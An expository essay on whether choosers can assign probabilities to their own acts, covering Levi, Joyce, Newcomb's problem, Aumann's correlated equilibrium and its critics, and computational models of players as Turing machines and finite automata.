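Isaac Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) gives a version of the betting argument that produces a definite probability. Suppose someone offers the driver a ticket worth $100 if she pays the vandal. She can buy the ticket and then pay him, so she profits on the ticket at any price below $100. If her highest price measures her probability, she is certain that she will pay. Levi holds that a person choosing among options must regard each as a serious possibility, so not paying is no longer an option for her. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so principles of rational choice would never rule anything out. Levi avoids this result by not letting her assign probabilities to her current options.

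Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, answers that offering the bet changes the probability it was supposed to measure. The bet on the driver's windscreen had the same problem, because it gave her a reason not to pay for protection. Rabinowicz adds that Spohn's reasoning applies equally to future acts. If it is right, the driver cannot assign a probability to paying next Friday, which most of those on Spohn's side want to allow.

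Levi replies that his argument always assumed that probabilities are betting rates, and that he does not think probabilities for one's own acts are incoherent. He calls them "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned". The betting argument therefore shows only that bets cannot measure the driver's probability of paying while she is making up her mind, not that she has no such probability.

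Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think that much of the remaining dispute is about words. They start from Frank Ramsey's 1926 definition of degrees of belief through choices between gambles. They compare a person's choices to a row of switches, whose settings reveal what she believes about everything else. A bet on one of the settings only adds a fixed reward to that setting, so Ramsey's model does not define a degree of belief about it. But anyone can extend the model. For example, a driver could carry a phone assistant that predicts her choices from her past behaviour, and we could count its probabilities as her degrees of belief.

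Joyce, Levi's main opponent in the paper, holds that a person's beliefs about her own decisions are self-fulfilling. As the driver becomes more confident that she will decide to pay, that confidence is itself evidence that she will, so she may ignore older evidence about what she tends to do. Ramsey would have called this state an intention and not a belief. Joyce agrees with Levi that her probability of paying must not count as a reason to pay. He too calls such probabilities "a kind of epiphenomena", but he thinks they are needed to explain her action.

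*Prediction and Decision* (2026) makes a similar distinction without mathematics. In its example, neuroscientists put a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime. She can predict the walk without having decided on it. If she decided to walk, she would also have a view of her future, but it would rest on her reasons for walking and not on evidence that she will.

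Even if the disagreement is partly verbal, refusing to call the driver's attitude a probability creates mathematical problems. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, warns that propositions without probabilities would make trouble for the usual definition of conditional probability and for the rule of updating on evidence. If x is the driver's probability of paying, her probability of a broken windscreen is 0.05x + 0.9(1 − x). Any probability for the windscreen would therefore fix x (0.39, for example, gives x = 0.6), so if she may not assign x while she deliberates, she may not assign the windscreen a probability either. She could still keep the conditional probabilities 0.05 and 0.9. Ramsey allowed for this when he wrote that one can believe q given p to some degree without any definite degree of belief in p. These are enough for her choice, but Jeffrey's single algebra also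 requires a probability for her paying.

### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists often test these views on Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put $1,000 in a clear box, and either $1 million or nothing in an opaque one. A player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. The opaque box contains the million only if the predictor expected her to take that box alone. The philosopher Robert Nozick reported in 1969 that people divided almost evenly over what to do, and that many on each side thought the other side silly.

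If the probability that he predicted her choice is 0.99, whichever choice she makes, Jeffrey's formula gives 0.99 · $1,000,000 = $990,000 for taking one box and 0.01 · $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 for taking both. This is evidential decision theory, which values an act by what it indicates. Causal decision theory instead uses what the act brings about, and Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes its formula as U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K), where each K is a hypothesis about how the things she cares about depend on what she does. Her choice cannot now change what is in the opaque box, so if q is her probability that the box is full, taking one box is worth $1,000,000q and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

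Levi thinks that this conflict depends on the probabilities he wants to ban. He describes the predictor's reliability as the probability of the chooser's act given the prediction. Suppose that 99 per cent of the people predicted to take one box do so, and 99 per cent of those predicted to take both do so. To work out the probability of each prediction given her choice, the chooser also needs r, the probability that the predictor predicted one box. But then her own probability of taking one box must be 0.99r + 0.01(1 − r). Evidential theory's recommendation can also depend on r. If r is 1/2, Jeffrey's formula again gives $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. If r is 1 in 100,000, one box is worth about $989 and both are worth about $1,000, so evidential theory also favours taking both. Levi concludes that if choosers have no probabilities for their own options, Newcomb's problem is not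 a proper decision problem.

The conclusion does not hold if the player believes, as originally assumed, that if she chooses one box, there is a 99 per cent chance that the predictor foresaw it. She can believe this without assigning a probability to her choice. Levi accepts theories that evaluate options by the probabilities of consequences given each option, and such a theory still gives an expected value of $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. Banning act probabilities would exclude Jeffrey's framework, but the disagreement about the boxes would remain.

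Jeffrey came to doubt that people in Newcomb's problem could see themselves as choosing freely. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) answers that they can. He argues that a chooser's beliefs about her acts are so closely tied to the causes of those acts that she can create evidence that outweighs the earlier correlation. He therefore counts the problem as a real counterexample to evidential theory. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, question the causal facts. If declining the $1,000 caused the predictor to have put the million in the box, causal theory would also recommend taking only one box.

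### Deliberation that changes the probabilities

In Newcomb's problem, the same act is best under causal theory for every q. In a 1978 example by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, the best act can change as the chooser makes up his mind. A man knows that Death has predicted which city he will be in and will be waiting in the predicted city. He is in Damascus and could go to Aleppo. Escaping is worth 100 to him, the journey is worth −20, and he thinks Death is never wrong. If d is his probability of staying, it is also his probability that Death is in Damascus. Staying is then worth 100(1 − d) and leaving is worth 100d − 20, so leaving looks better as he becomes more confident that he will stay.

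Brian Skyrms, in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), treated deliberation as a process in which a person's act probabilities and expected utilities keep changing each other. In the passage that Herrmann quotes, she follows "some simple dynamical rule" for making up her mind, and the rule has to reflect her knowledge that she maximizes expected utility. For example, the man could work out the average of his options' values, weighted by his current probabilities, and shift probability towards any option that beats it. Suppose his rule is

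new probability = (90 · old probability + excess) / (90 + total excess),

where an option's excess is the amount by which it beats the average, or zero if it does not. If d is 0.5, staying is worth 50, leaving is worth 30 and the average is 40. Staying has an excess of 10, so d becomes (45 + 10)/100 = 0.55. The next values are about 0.571 and 0.583, and they approach 0.6, where both options are worth 40 and he has no reason to change further. Replacing 90 with a larger number would make him change his mind more slowly. For the driver, paying is better by $330 at every step, so her probability of paying approaches 1.

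Act probabilities are useful here, despite Spohn's objection, because the man uses his own likely location to estimate Death's. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce (2012) requires a chooser to maximize causal expected utility using all her evidence about what her acts are likely to cause. She may then rationally choose an act she knows she will regret.

Skyrms avoided Levi's difficulty partly by having the chooser follow a rule of thumb instead of calculating everything at each step, so she need not foresee where her deliberation will end. Skyrms had written earlier that decision theory must avoid assuming either too much self-knowledge or too little, since a person who already knows what she will do has no decision to make. Frederic Schick had argued in 1979 that foreknowledge removes the choice even if the chooser doesn't expect to choose rationally, as long as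 she knows what rule she will follow. Jeffrey accepted that the probability of the preferred act is 1 by the time she acts, if the act is fully in her power, but he thought it could be lower before then because her preferences might still change.

Joyce maintains that an act can remain open to a chooser even when she is certain she will not perform it, because she could change her mind and so change her evidence. Herrmann objects that this gives her a power she is certain she will never use, and so violates the austerity requirement.

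### Which propositions are hers to make true

Jeffrey counts a proposition as an act if the chooser can make it true whenever she wants, but nothing in his theory identifies those propositions. The driver's algebra contains "I pay" and "it rains tonight", each with a probability and a desirability, and whoever sets up the problem has to say which of them is an option. This is why Herrmann thinks Jeffrey's theory still falls short of richness.

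Herrmann proposes that a chooser sees a set of alternatives as under her control if their probabilities follow their desirabilities as she learns things. Suppose a neighbour may tell the driver that the vandal now breaks nine windscreens in ten whether or not people pay. If that is true, the expected loss is $370 if she pays and $360 if she doesn't. Her probability of not paying is 1 given that she hears this news, and her probability of paying is 1 given that she hears nothing. By contrast, learning that her garden badly needs water would make rain more desirable to her but no more probable.

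The strongest version requires that some possible piece of news, or no news at all, would make each alternative the most desirable, and that whenever an alternative becomes the most desirable, its probability rises to 1. On this account, before the neighbour speaks, the driver's probability of not paying equals her probability of hearing the news. She is uncertain about her act because she is uncertain about what she has yet to learn, which can include the result of an unfinished calculation.

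A weaker version, which covers trying, requires that hearing the news make the better alternative more probable than the truth of the news alone would, but the probability need not reach 1. Herrmann applies this version to a case from Vavova's reply to Hájek, in which a runner deciding whether to run a marathon has evidence that she might give up even if she decides to run it.

The condition could hold by accident, and Herrmann leaves open whether it is enough for control. Suppose the driver's husband hears whatever she hears and always makes the better choice about the vandal for her. Her probabilities for "the vandal gets his $10" would follow its desirability perfectly, though she decides nothing. Herrmann also agrees with Levi that once the driver has taken in all her information, she is certain what she will do. His account still includes deliberation, but no moment at which she could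 still have done otherwise.

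## Aumann's state space that includes the players' choices

The vandal can estimate how likely the driver is to pay him, whether or not she can say so herself. Classical game theory made little use of such estimates. It assigned probabilities to weather and dice, but used equilibrium to analyze the choices of rational people. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, tried to end this division by including every player's choice in the state of the world.

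Aumann thought the usual argument for Nash equilibrium was circular. A player plays her equilibrium strategy only if she believes that the others will play theirs, and they play theirs only if they believe the same of her. The argument works if everyone knows what everyone else is doing, but he considered that assumption restrictive.

Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey proposed in 1982 that players should simply maximize expected utility, using whatever probabilities they have for each other's moves. Levi (1998), in *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium*, reports their observation that no standard of Bayesian rationality specifies where those probabilities should come from. Rational players might therefore not reach a Nash equilibrium or any other solution game theorists had defined. Aumann objected that Kadane and Larkey had ignored one source of information, since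 a rational player must consider how the others reason about her.

### The model and the theorem

Suppose Ann and Bob are driving towards a narrow bridge from opposite ends, and each can give way or go. The payoffs are those of Aumann's example, a version of the game of chicken, with Ann's first:

| | Bob gives way | Bob goes |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gives way | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Ann goes | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

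Aumann adds four things to a game. The first is a finite set of states, each of which specifies everything that any player might be uncertain about, including what every player does. Second, each player has an information partition, which divides the states into cells, and she learns only which cell contains the true state. Third, all players have the same prior probability distribution over the states, called the common prior. Fourth, a function gives each player's action at each state. A player's action is the same throughout each of her own cells, because she knows what she does.

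For the bridge, three states are enough:

| State | Ann | Bob | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gives way | gives way | 1/3 |
| 2 | gives way | goes | 1/3 |
| 3 | goes | gives way | 1/3 |

Ann's cells are {1, 2} and {3}, and Bob's are {1, 3} and {2}.

A player is Bayes rational at a state if, given her cell, no other action has a higher expected payoff than the one she takes. In the cell {1, 2}, Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to give way or go. Her expected payoff is 0.5 · 6 + 0.5 · 2 = 4 from giving way and 0.5 · 7 + 0.5 · 0 = 3.5 from going. In the cell {3}, she knows that Bob is giving way, so she gets 7 from going and 6 from giving way. Her action is therefore the best one at every state, and so is Bob's, by symmetry.

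Aumann proved that if every player is Bayes rational at every state, the players' actions form a correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over joint actions such that no player, told only their own action, gains by choosing another. For example, if a traffic officer draws one of the three states at random and tells each driver only what that driver should do, the drivers have no reason to disobey.

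The proof takes only a few lines. Let s be the function that gives everyone's actions, and let hᵢ be player i's payoff. Suppose player i considers a rule g for disobeying, such as "go whenever told to give way". The rule can depend only on what she is told, which is the same throughout any cell P, so g picks a single action there. Bayes rationality means that no single action beats hers in that cell:

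E(hᵢ(s) | P) ≥ E(hᵢ(s with g in place of i's action) | P).

Multiplying both sides by the probability of P and adding up over all her cells gives

E(hᵢ(s)) ≥ E(hᵢ(s with g in place of i's action)),

which is the definition of a correlated equilibrium. The converse also holds. Given any correlated equilibrium, we can treat the officer's possible draws as the states and each player's instruction as her information, and everyone is then Bayes rational.

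Aumann shows that rationality at every state amounts to common knowledge of rationality, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *Approximate Knowledge of Rationality and Correlated Equilibria* (Germano and Zuazo-Garin, 2012) weakens this condition by requiring only that players believe, with at least some given probability, that the others are rational. The result is a constrained form of correlated equilibrium.

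### What correlation adds

On average, Ann and Bob each get (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 in this equilibrium, or 10 in total. The game also has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, neither driver randomizes, and one goes while the other gives way. In the third, each gives way with probability 2/3 and expects 4⅔. A lottery over these three equilibria could give the drivers at most 9⅓ in total on average, which is less than 10.

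Correlated equilibria are also easier to compute, because their defining conditions are linear. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of the three states and p₄ the probability of a collision. Ann obeys an instruction to give way if 2p₂ ≥ p₁, and an instruction to go if p₃ ≥ 2p₄. Bob's conditions are the same with p₂ and p₃ exchanged. Among the probabilities that satisfy all four conditions, p₁ = 1/2 and p₂ = p₃ = 1/4 give the highest total payoff, with 5.25 for each driver. An officer would not help in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player told to cooperate always does better by defecting.

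In Aumann's model, each player chooses a definite action, and the probabilities describe what the other players don't know, so no player has to randomize. Aumann found it hard to believe that serious people base important decisions on coin flips, and he noted that a player who randomizes in a Nash equilibrium gains nothing by it directly.

This matters most with three or more players. In one of Aumann's examples, players 1 and 2 each choose between two actions and player 3 chooses among three. If player 3 takes the middle option, everyone gets 2 when the first two players match and nothing when they don't. Each of player 3's other options gives him 3 for one of the two ways of matching, and gives the others nothing in that case. If he expects a match and thinks the two ways equally likely, he chooses the middle option because its expected payoff is 2, compared with 1.5 for each of the others.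 In every Nash equilibrium, however, each player gets at most 1. Player 3 can expect a match even if players 1 and 2 do not collude. Aumann suggests that everyone might know that those two went to the same business school, while player 3 doesn't know what it teaches.

### The outside observer

The states seem to leave Ann no freedom, since she gives way at state 1 and there is no version of state 1 in which she goes. Aumann replied that the model describes the point of view of an outside observer. Ann can do whatever she wants, but the observer does not know in advance what she will want.

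The players need this point of view too. Suppose state 1 is the true state. Ann knows that state 3 has not occurred, but Bob does not, so she has to keep state 3 in her model to work out what he expects her to do.

Aumann says that Ann conditions on the information behind her choice, and not on the choice itself, when she guesses what Bob will do. This answers the further worry that her choice should not help her guess his. If she received the information {1, 2} and went anyway, she would still think Bob equally likely to give way or go, so she would expect only 3.5 from disobeying. If she followed evidential decision theory and took her own going as a sign that the true state was 3, she would expect 7.

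The model drops one of the assumptions in the Cartesian separation, because acts are now events with probabilities. But it leaves the partitions, the prior and the function from states to actions outside every state. Aumann argues that no player can be uncertain about another's partition. If Ann did not know what Bob could distinguish, the states would be incomplete descriptions, and we would have to split them until each one specified what he could distinguish. He compares the list of states to a code book or dictionary. Ann may not know what Bob has learned, but she knows everything he could have learned and what he would do in each case.

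In Nash's definition, each player in turn stands outside the model while we vary her strategy, whereas Aumann's model includes all the players and leaves outside only an observer with no actions or payoffs. This is an advantage for predicting what the players will do, but it explains less about how a player decides. Her action is a given function of the state, and Bayes rationality requires only that she could not have done better.

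The difference matters for Levi's requirement that every option remain a serious possibility during deliberation. Levi counts even some things with probability zero as serious possibilities, such as an endless series of fair coin tosses in which the proportion of heads never settles at one half. But in Aumann's model, Ann's information completely rules out her going, since she gives way at both states in {1, 2}. By Levi's standard she has only one option left, so comparing 4 with 3.5 is pointless.

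This does not undermine the theorem as a claim about what an observer should expect. The comparison uses Ann's probabilities for Bob's action, which Levi allows. The common prior is harder to defend against Levi, because it covers Ann's acts as well as Bob's and Ann is supposed to share it. If she may not assign probabilities to her own acts, she can share the prior only before she starts to deliberate.

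### A state that fixes the action

Ann calculates the 3.5 by averaging the 7 she would get by going at state 1 and the 0 she would get by going at state 2. The 0 is the payoff table's entry for a collision, but no state in the model contains a collision. Although each state is supposed to describe everything relevant, none describes what would happen if Ann did something else.

In *Knowledge, belief and counterfactual reasoning in games*, an essay from 1996, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker (2016) distinguishes the players' reasoning from that of the theorist who models them. He argues that both kinds of reasoning need a theory of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if something were different. He points out that deciding what to do means thinking about situations that one knows will never occur. In a game, a player also has to consider what the others believe about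 the effects of her choices.

The "if" of ordinary logic doesn't work for this, because it makes a statement true whenever its first part is false. At state 2, where Ann gives way, "if Ann goes, Bob stops in time" and "if Ann goes, they collide" would both be true. Demski and Garrabrant's agent that takes the five-dollar bill makes a mistake of this kind. The economist Hyun Song Shin instead used the philosopher David Lewis's account, which evaluates the statement in the most similar situation where its first part is true. Someone must then choose which situations count as similar. Aumann's formula contains an implicit choice, because it changes Ann's action and leaves Bob's as it was.

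Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, says that the theorem needs a separate assumption that Ann's beliefs about Bob stay the same whichever act we suppose she chooses. In Savage's theory, states are independent of the act because they do not include it. When the state includes Ann's act, we have to assume this independence.

The statistician Gabriel Frahm argues in *A Note on Correlated Equilibrium and Bayesian Rationality* (2015) that players in Aumann's model cannot satisfy such an assumption. He supposes that each player's action determines how the others respond. Say that Ann and Bob both give way and know it, and that Ann gives way whenever Bob does. If Bob would still give way if Ann went, then going would make Ann give way, which is a contradiction. Frahm concludes that whenever one player changes strategy, all the others must change theirs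 too. His proof requires only that the players agree about which events have probability zero, which a common prior guarantees.

He applies this to two prisoners whose lawyer will announce both statements in court. If their choices must change together, the choices either always match or always differ. If the choices always match, both prisoners do best by keeping quiet. If neither can tell what the other plans, both confess. Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, describes this as the difference between knowing another player's strategy and having a belief about it. He considers independence reasonable only for beliefs, and concludes that correlated equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for rationality.

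Frahm's proof chains two counterfactuals, which is not generally valid. Suppose Ann and Bob are both driving. If Ann had stayed at home, Bob would still be driving, and if Bob is driving, as he is, then Ann is driving too. It doesn't follow that if Ann had stayed at home, she would be driving. The second statement is true because of what Ann actually does, so we can't rely on it once we suppose she does something else. But Frahm is right that nothing in the states makes the players' choices independent. Aumann's formula adds that independence, and a different formula could leave it out.

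Frahm also gives an everyday case where one person's action does depend on another's. Mary has to book a table at one of two restaurants and cannot tell Joe which she has chosen. Joe will telephone to find out, so he arrives at the right place whatever she does. Most game theorists would say that Joe has a fixed strategy, "phone and go where the table is", and that only his action varies. This answer works because the model can include the phone call as a move. It works less well if Joe can read Mary's intentions in her face before she acts.

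### Disputes over the common prior

Savage allowed two reasonable people to have different probabilities, but Aumann required players to start with the same probabilities and to differ only because they had received different information. He acknowledged that this was the one part of his model that did not follow from the Bayesian approach. He defended it by saying that people ask experts for probabilities but not for tastes, and criticize each other for wishful thinking.

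He also showed how little the theorem says without it. The numbers in this table are what the column player pays the row player:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

With a common prior, the only correlated equilibrium is Top and Left, which gives the row player a payoff of 1. Without a common prior, the players can avoid Top and Left entirely. The row player then wins 9 if their choices match (Middle with Centre, or Bottom with Right) and loses 9 if they don't. If the row player always thinks the chance of a match is 2/3, and the column player always thinks it is 1/3, each expects to win 3. Each would get only 2 by switching to the safe choice of Top or Left, so both are Bayes rational, even though the game is zero-sum.

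The economist Faruk Gul asked what the prior was supposed to represent. As Hédoin explains, it might describe what players believed at some earlier time, but then their beliefs need not have been the same. Or it might be a notation for what they believe now about each other's choices and beliefs, and then it has no meaning of its own. Aumann replied that the earlier time could be hypothetical. He proved that players have a common prior if people with the same information always assign the same probabilities and everyone updates by Bayes' rule. Hédoin reasonably objects that the first of these conditions just restates the common prior assumption.

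The assumption also makes a doubtful prediction about financial markets. If two traders have a common prior, each should treat the other's willingness to trade as information about the asset's value, and they should not trade merely because their opinions differ. But people evidently do trade for that reason. Following the economist Herbert Gintis, Hédoin considers whether shared probabilities come from belonging to the same community. This could explain why drivers in one town agree about who usually gives way at the bridge, but their agreement would then come from their shared history, not their rationality.

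*Correlated Equilibrium with Generalized Information Structures* (Brandenburger, Dekel and Geanakoplos, 1992) suggests that some differences in priors could be mistakes. In its model, players can take information at face value. Suppose Ann hears "state 1" when the state is 1 and "state 1 or 2" when it is 2. On hearing "state 1 or 2", she should infer that the state is 2, but this requires considering what she would have heard in state 1. Brandenburger and colleagues point out that people rarely read newspapers this way. They prove that any equilibrium in which players make errors of this general kind is equivalent, for the players' decisions, to one without errors but possibly with different priors. Conversely, any equilibrium with different priors is equivalent to one with a common prior and errors. An observer who sees only the players' choices and expected payoffs cannot tell whether the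 players make errors or have different priors.

### Deriving the prior from bets

Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, derive a common prior without assuming one. They have the outside observer bet with the players. They assume that a player who chooses one strategy over another would accept a bet that pays her the chosen strategy's payoff minus the other's. The observer can choose the size of each bet. An outcome is jointly coherent if no combination of these bets makes money for the observer at that outcome without risking a loss at any other.

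In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates accepts a bet that pays her 3 − 5 = −2 if the other cooperates and 0 − 1 = −1 if the other defects. The observer profits either way, so cooperation is incoherent. Nau and McCardle prove that an outcome is jointly coherent exactly when it has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. Their proof uses a standard result about linear inequalities to show that either the observer can choose a set of bets that earns a profit at that outcome with no risk of loss, or some correlated equilibrium gives the outcome positive probability. Players who reach a jointly coherent outcome therefore act *as if* they had a common prior, even if they have never thought about one.

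The bets in the previous section changed the behaviour they were supposed to measure. Nau and McCardle partly avoid this by having the observer put the sizes of the bets in sealed envelopes, one for each strategy. Players open them only after choosing.

The weak point is that the observer bets against the group. Nau and McCardle discuss this game, which comes from the economist Douglas Bernheim:

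| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| Middle | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

The row player might play Top because he expects Right, which the column player might play because she expects Bottom, and so on in a circle. Each choice is a best response to some belief the player could hold, but the only jointly coherent outcome is Middle and Centre. If they play Top and Left, for example, the observer's bets cost the row player 12 and pay the column player 9, so the observer gains 3. But the column player has outguessed her opponent and has no reason to mind. Requiring players to protect the *group* from the observer comes close to requiring that they never both expect to outguess each other, which the common prior had ruled out.

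### Players who may be seen through

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, in *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013), drop the assumption that a deviation leaves everyone else's choice unchanged. For each state, player and alternative strategy, their model specifies the state that would result if the player switched to that strategy, and the other players may act differently in that new state. Ordinary game theory is the special case where players are opaque, so nobody reacts to a switch.

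Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma both intend to cooperate. Ann believes that if she decided to defect, Bob would notice with probability t, perhaps from her expression, and would defect as well. Cooperating gives her 3, and defecting gives her an expected 5(1 − t) + t = 5 − 4t, so she does at least as well by cooperating if t is 1/2 or more. If Bob thinks the same way, both can rationally cooperate in a game they play once, even if neither cares about the other or expects to meet again.

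Halpern and Pass also ask what remains possible if all players are rational, believe that the others would still be rational if they themselves switched strategies, and so on. They answer with a weaker form of dominance. They eliminate a strategy only if its best possible payoff is lower than another strategy's worst, and then repeat this with the remaining strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating can yield as much as 3 and defecting as little as 1, so cooperation survives.

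The theory does not determine how large t should be. Ann may badly overestimate how easily Bob reads her, and he may make the same mistake about her. As long as both cooperate, neither switches, so neither finds out what the other would have noticed.

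## Players as computing machines

Aumann's model includes what Ann does at the bridge but not how she decides. Binmore thought game theorists could no longer leave out how players decide. In *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), he complained that he could easily name at least ten definitions of equilibrium, each with a serious claim to be the right one for games in which a move may reveal information. In the second part (1988), he explored modeling rational players as computing machines.

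Binmore made the case more directly in a later paper, which the economist Eddie Dekel answered in his *Discussion of "Foundations of Game Theory"*. Binmore objected that in models like Aumann's, the state already specifies each player's action, so nobody makes a conscious choice. Addressing that problem, he wrote, would mean "actively modeling the players as computing machines". A machine's program also fixes what it would do in situations that never arise, which Aumann's states leave open.

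Dekel thought this criticism of Aumann's approach was too strong, because each player's own list of states can leave out her choice. He also doubted that machines were a better starting point than psychology, since choosing them rests on intuition too.

### Machines that predict each other

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a finite set of internal states and an endless tape divided into cells, each containing a symbol. At each step, the machine reads one cell. The symbol there and the machine's current state determine what it writes in the cell, which way it moves along the tape and which state it enters next. It halts if it reaches a final state and otherwise runs forever. *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (Rubinstein 1998) explains that many other definitions of computation have turned out to be equivalent to this one, which has persuaded researchers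 that a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine, given its description.

The halting problem is to determine, for every machine and every input, whether the machine will halt on that input. No Turing machine can solve it. Suppose one could, and call it the checker. We could then build a machine that takes the description of any machine, uses the checker to determine whether that machine halts when given its own description, and then does the opposite. Given its own description, our new machine would halt if and only if it did not halt, so the checker cannot exist.

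The diagonal argument also applies to games. In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails. Ann wins a dollar if their choices match, and Bob wins it if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, suppose that both players are Turing machines with unlimited time and that each has the other's source code. If both predicted correctly, Ann would match Bob's choice, and Bob would choose the opposite of Ann's. No pair of choices meets both conditions, so the machines cannot both predict correctly. If each tried to predict the other by running its code, neither would ever finish.

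Binmore imagined players exchanging their programs before a game. In the passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, he says that a universal machine can predict its opponents but cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game". More computing power would not help. If both players had a halting oracle, an imaginary device that solves the halting problem for ordinary Turing machines, they could predict any ordinary machine but not, in general, each other.

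A player could still do without a prediction if some machine always found a best reply another way. Rubinstein shows that whether such a machine exists depends on the game and on what a player does if her machine never halts. In the battle of the sexes, Ann and Bob want to go to the same place but disagree about which. Their payoffs are 2 and 1 if both go to A, 1 and 2 if both go to B, and zero if they go to different places. Suppose a player whose machine never halts goes to B. Ann can then use a machine that runs Bob's program with hers as the input and copies the result. This gives her a best reply even if Bob's program never halts, because hers then never halts either and they both go to B.

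No machine can do this for the row player in the next game, where a player whose machine fails to halt plays B. The table gives only the row player's payoffs, because the argument does not depend on the column player's:

| | Column player plays A | Column player plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row player plays A | 3 | 1 |
| Row player plays B | 1 | 0 |
| Row player plays C | 0 | 2 |

The row player's best reply is A against A, and C against B. But the column player can use a program that runs the row player's machine, plays B if the result is A, and plays A if the result is C, so the row player's choice is wrong in both cases. If her machine never halts, she plays B, which is never a best reply. Rubinstein credits many of these ideas to Binmore and to a 1990 paper by Luca Anderlini. He doubts that we can learn much from them about real limits on rationality, because he thinks limits on time, memory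 and observation cause the more interesting difficulties.

### Strategies with no computable best reply

Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, study repeated games in which later payoffs count for less. They prove that in many of these games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a Turing machine can play some strategies to which no Turing machine can play a best reply. Bob can therefore choose a program without seeing Ann's and still ensure that hers is not a best reply to it.

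A simple case with long-run average payoffs shows how this can happen. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 4 (instead of the 5 in the earlier table) and the other gets 0. Bob numbers all the Turing machines. He counts Ann's move in round n as a mistake if machine n, when given the number n, prints that same move. Machine n may take a long time to print its move, so in round r Bob runs each of the first r machines for r steps. He cooperates until he finds a mistake, then defects forever.

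Ann can avoid mistakes because machine n prints at most one of the two moves, so in round n she can play a move it doesn't print. She then averages at least 3. But no program can avoid every mistake for her. If she follows a program, some machine k takes any number n and prints the move her program makes in round n against an opponent who has always cooperated. Unless Bob has already caught her, she makes a mistake in round k, because her move is the one machine k prints when given k. Bob eventually finds this mistake, and from then on she gets at most 1 per round.

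Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, prove a stronger result, extending work by Vicki Knoblauch. They restrict Bob to strategies that run in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time for each round grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of rounds played. One such strategy has a best reply, but any computable reply gives Ann an average payoff at least 1 lower than the best reply would, even if losses from her opening moves are ignored.

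In matching pennies, by contrast, there is a computable strategy that does as well as possible in the long run against every polynomial-time opponent. If Ann predicts Bob's choice, she can win the round whichever side he picks, so he cannot punish her for earlier moves.

### Finite automata in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Many economists have used a much weaker machine, the finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and no tape. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. For example, two states are enough for the "grim" strategy, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever. Rubinstein studies a game in which each player chooses an automaton to play an infinitely repeated game with discounting. Players prefer higher payoffs and automata with fewer states.

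Two grim automata are not in equilibrium in this game. Since both always cooperate, neither ever uses its defecting state, so either player could remove that state and get the same payoff with a simpler machine. Each state must therefore be used at some point. In one equilibrium, both automata defect in the first round and then cooperate, returning to the defecting state for a round if the opponent defects. A player who defects during the cooperative phase gets 4 + δ over two rounds instead of 3 + 3δ, where δ is the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this one's. Defecting therefore does not pay if δ is above 1/2. (This equilibrium also requires that states be cheap enough.)

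Rubinstein proves that in any Nash equilibrium of this game, if one player makes the same move in two rounds, the other player's move is also the same in both. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that the players' moves either always match or always differ. The players cannot, for example, both cooperate for two rounds and then take turns defecting. A player who needed extra states to count the rounds could save them by watching the opponent's moves instead.

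Automata can also make cooperation possible when the number of rounds is fixed. If ordinary players know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly T times, they defect throughout in every equilibrium. But an automaton that cooperates with a cooperator until the last round and then defects needs at least T states, because it has to count the rounds. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that limits on the number of states can support cooperation even when the automata have more than T states. If the limit grows as a polynomial in T and T is large enough, some equilibrium comes close to full cooperation. The players use their first moves to exchange and confirm messages, and keeping track of these takes up states that they could otherwise use for counting. Rubinstein finds this use of moves as a code artificial. He also doubts that people who cooperate in such games do so because they cannot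 count.

Herbert Simon, who had pioneered the study of bounded rationality, told Rubinstein that models like these were not based on observation, and that economists needed evidence about how people reason before building more. Rubinstein answered that he was trying to clarify concepts, not predict behaviour. This is a reasonable defence of the theorems, but it means they give little support to Binmore's proposal, which was to describe how players actually reach an equilibrium.

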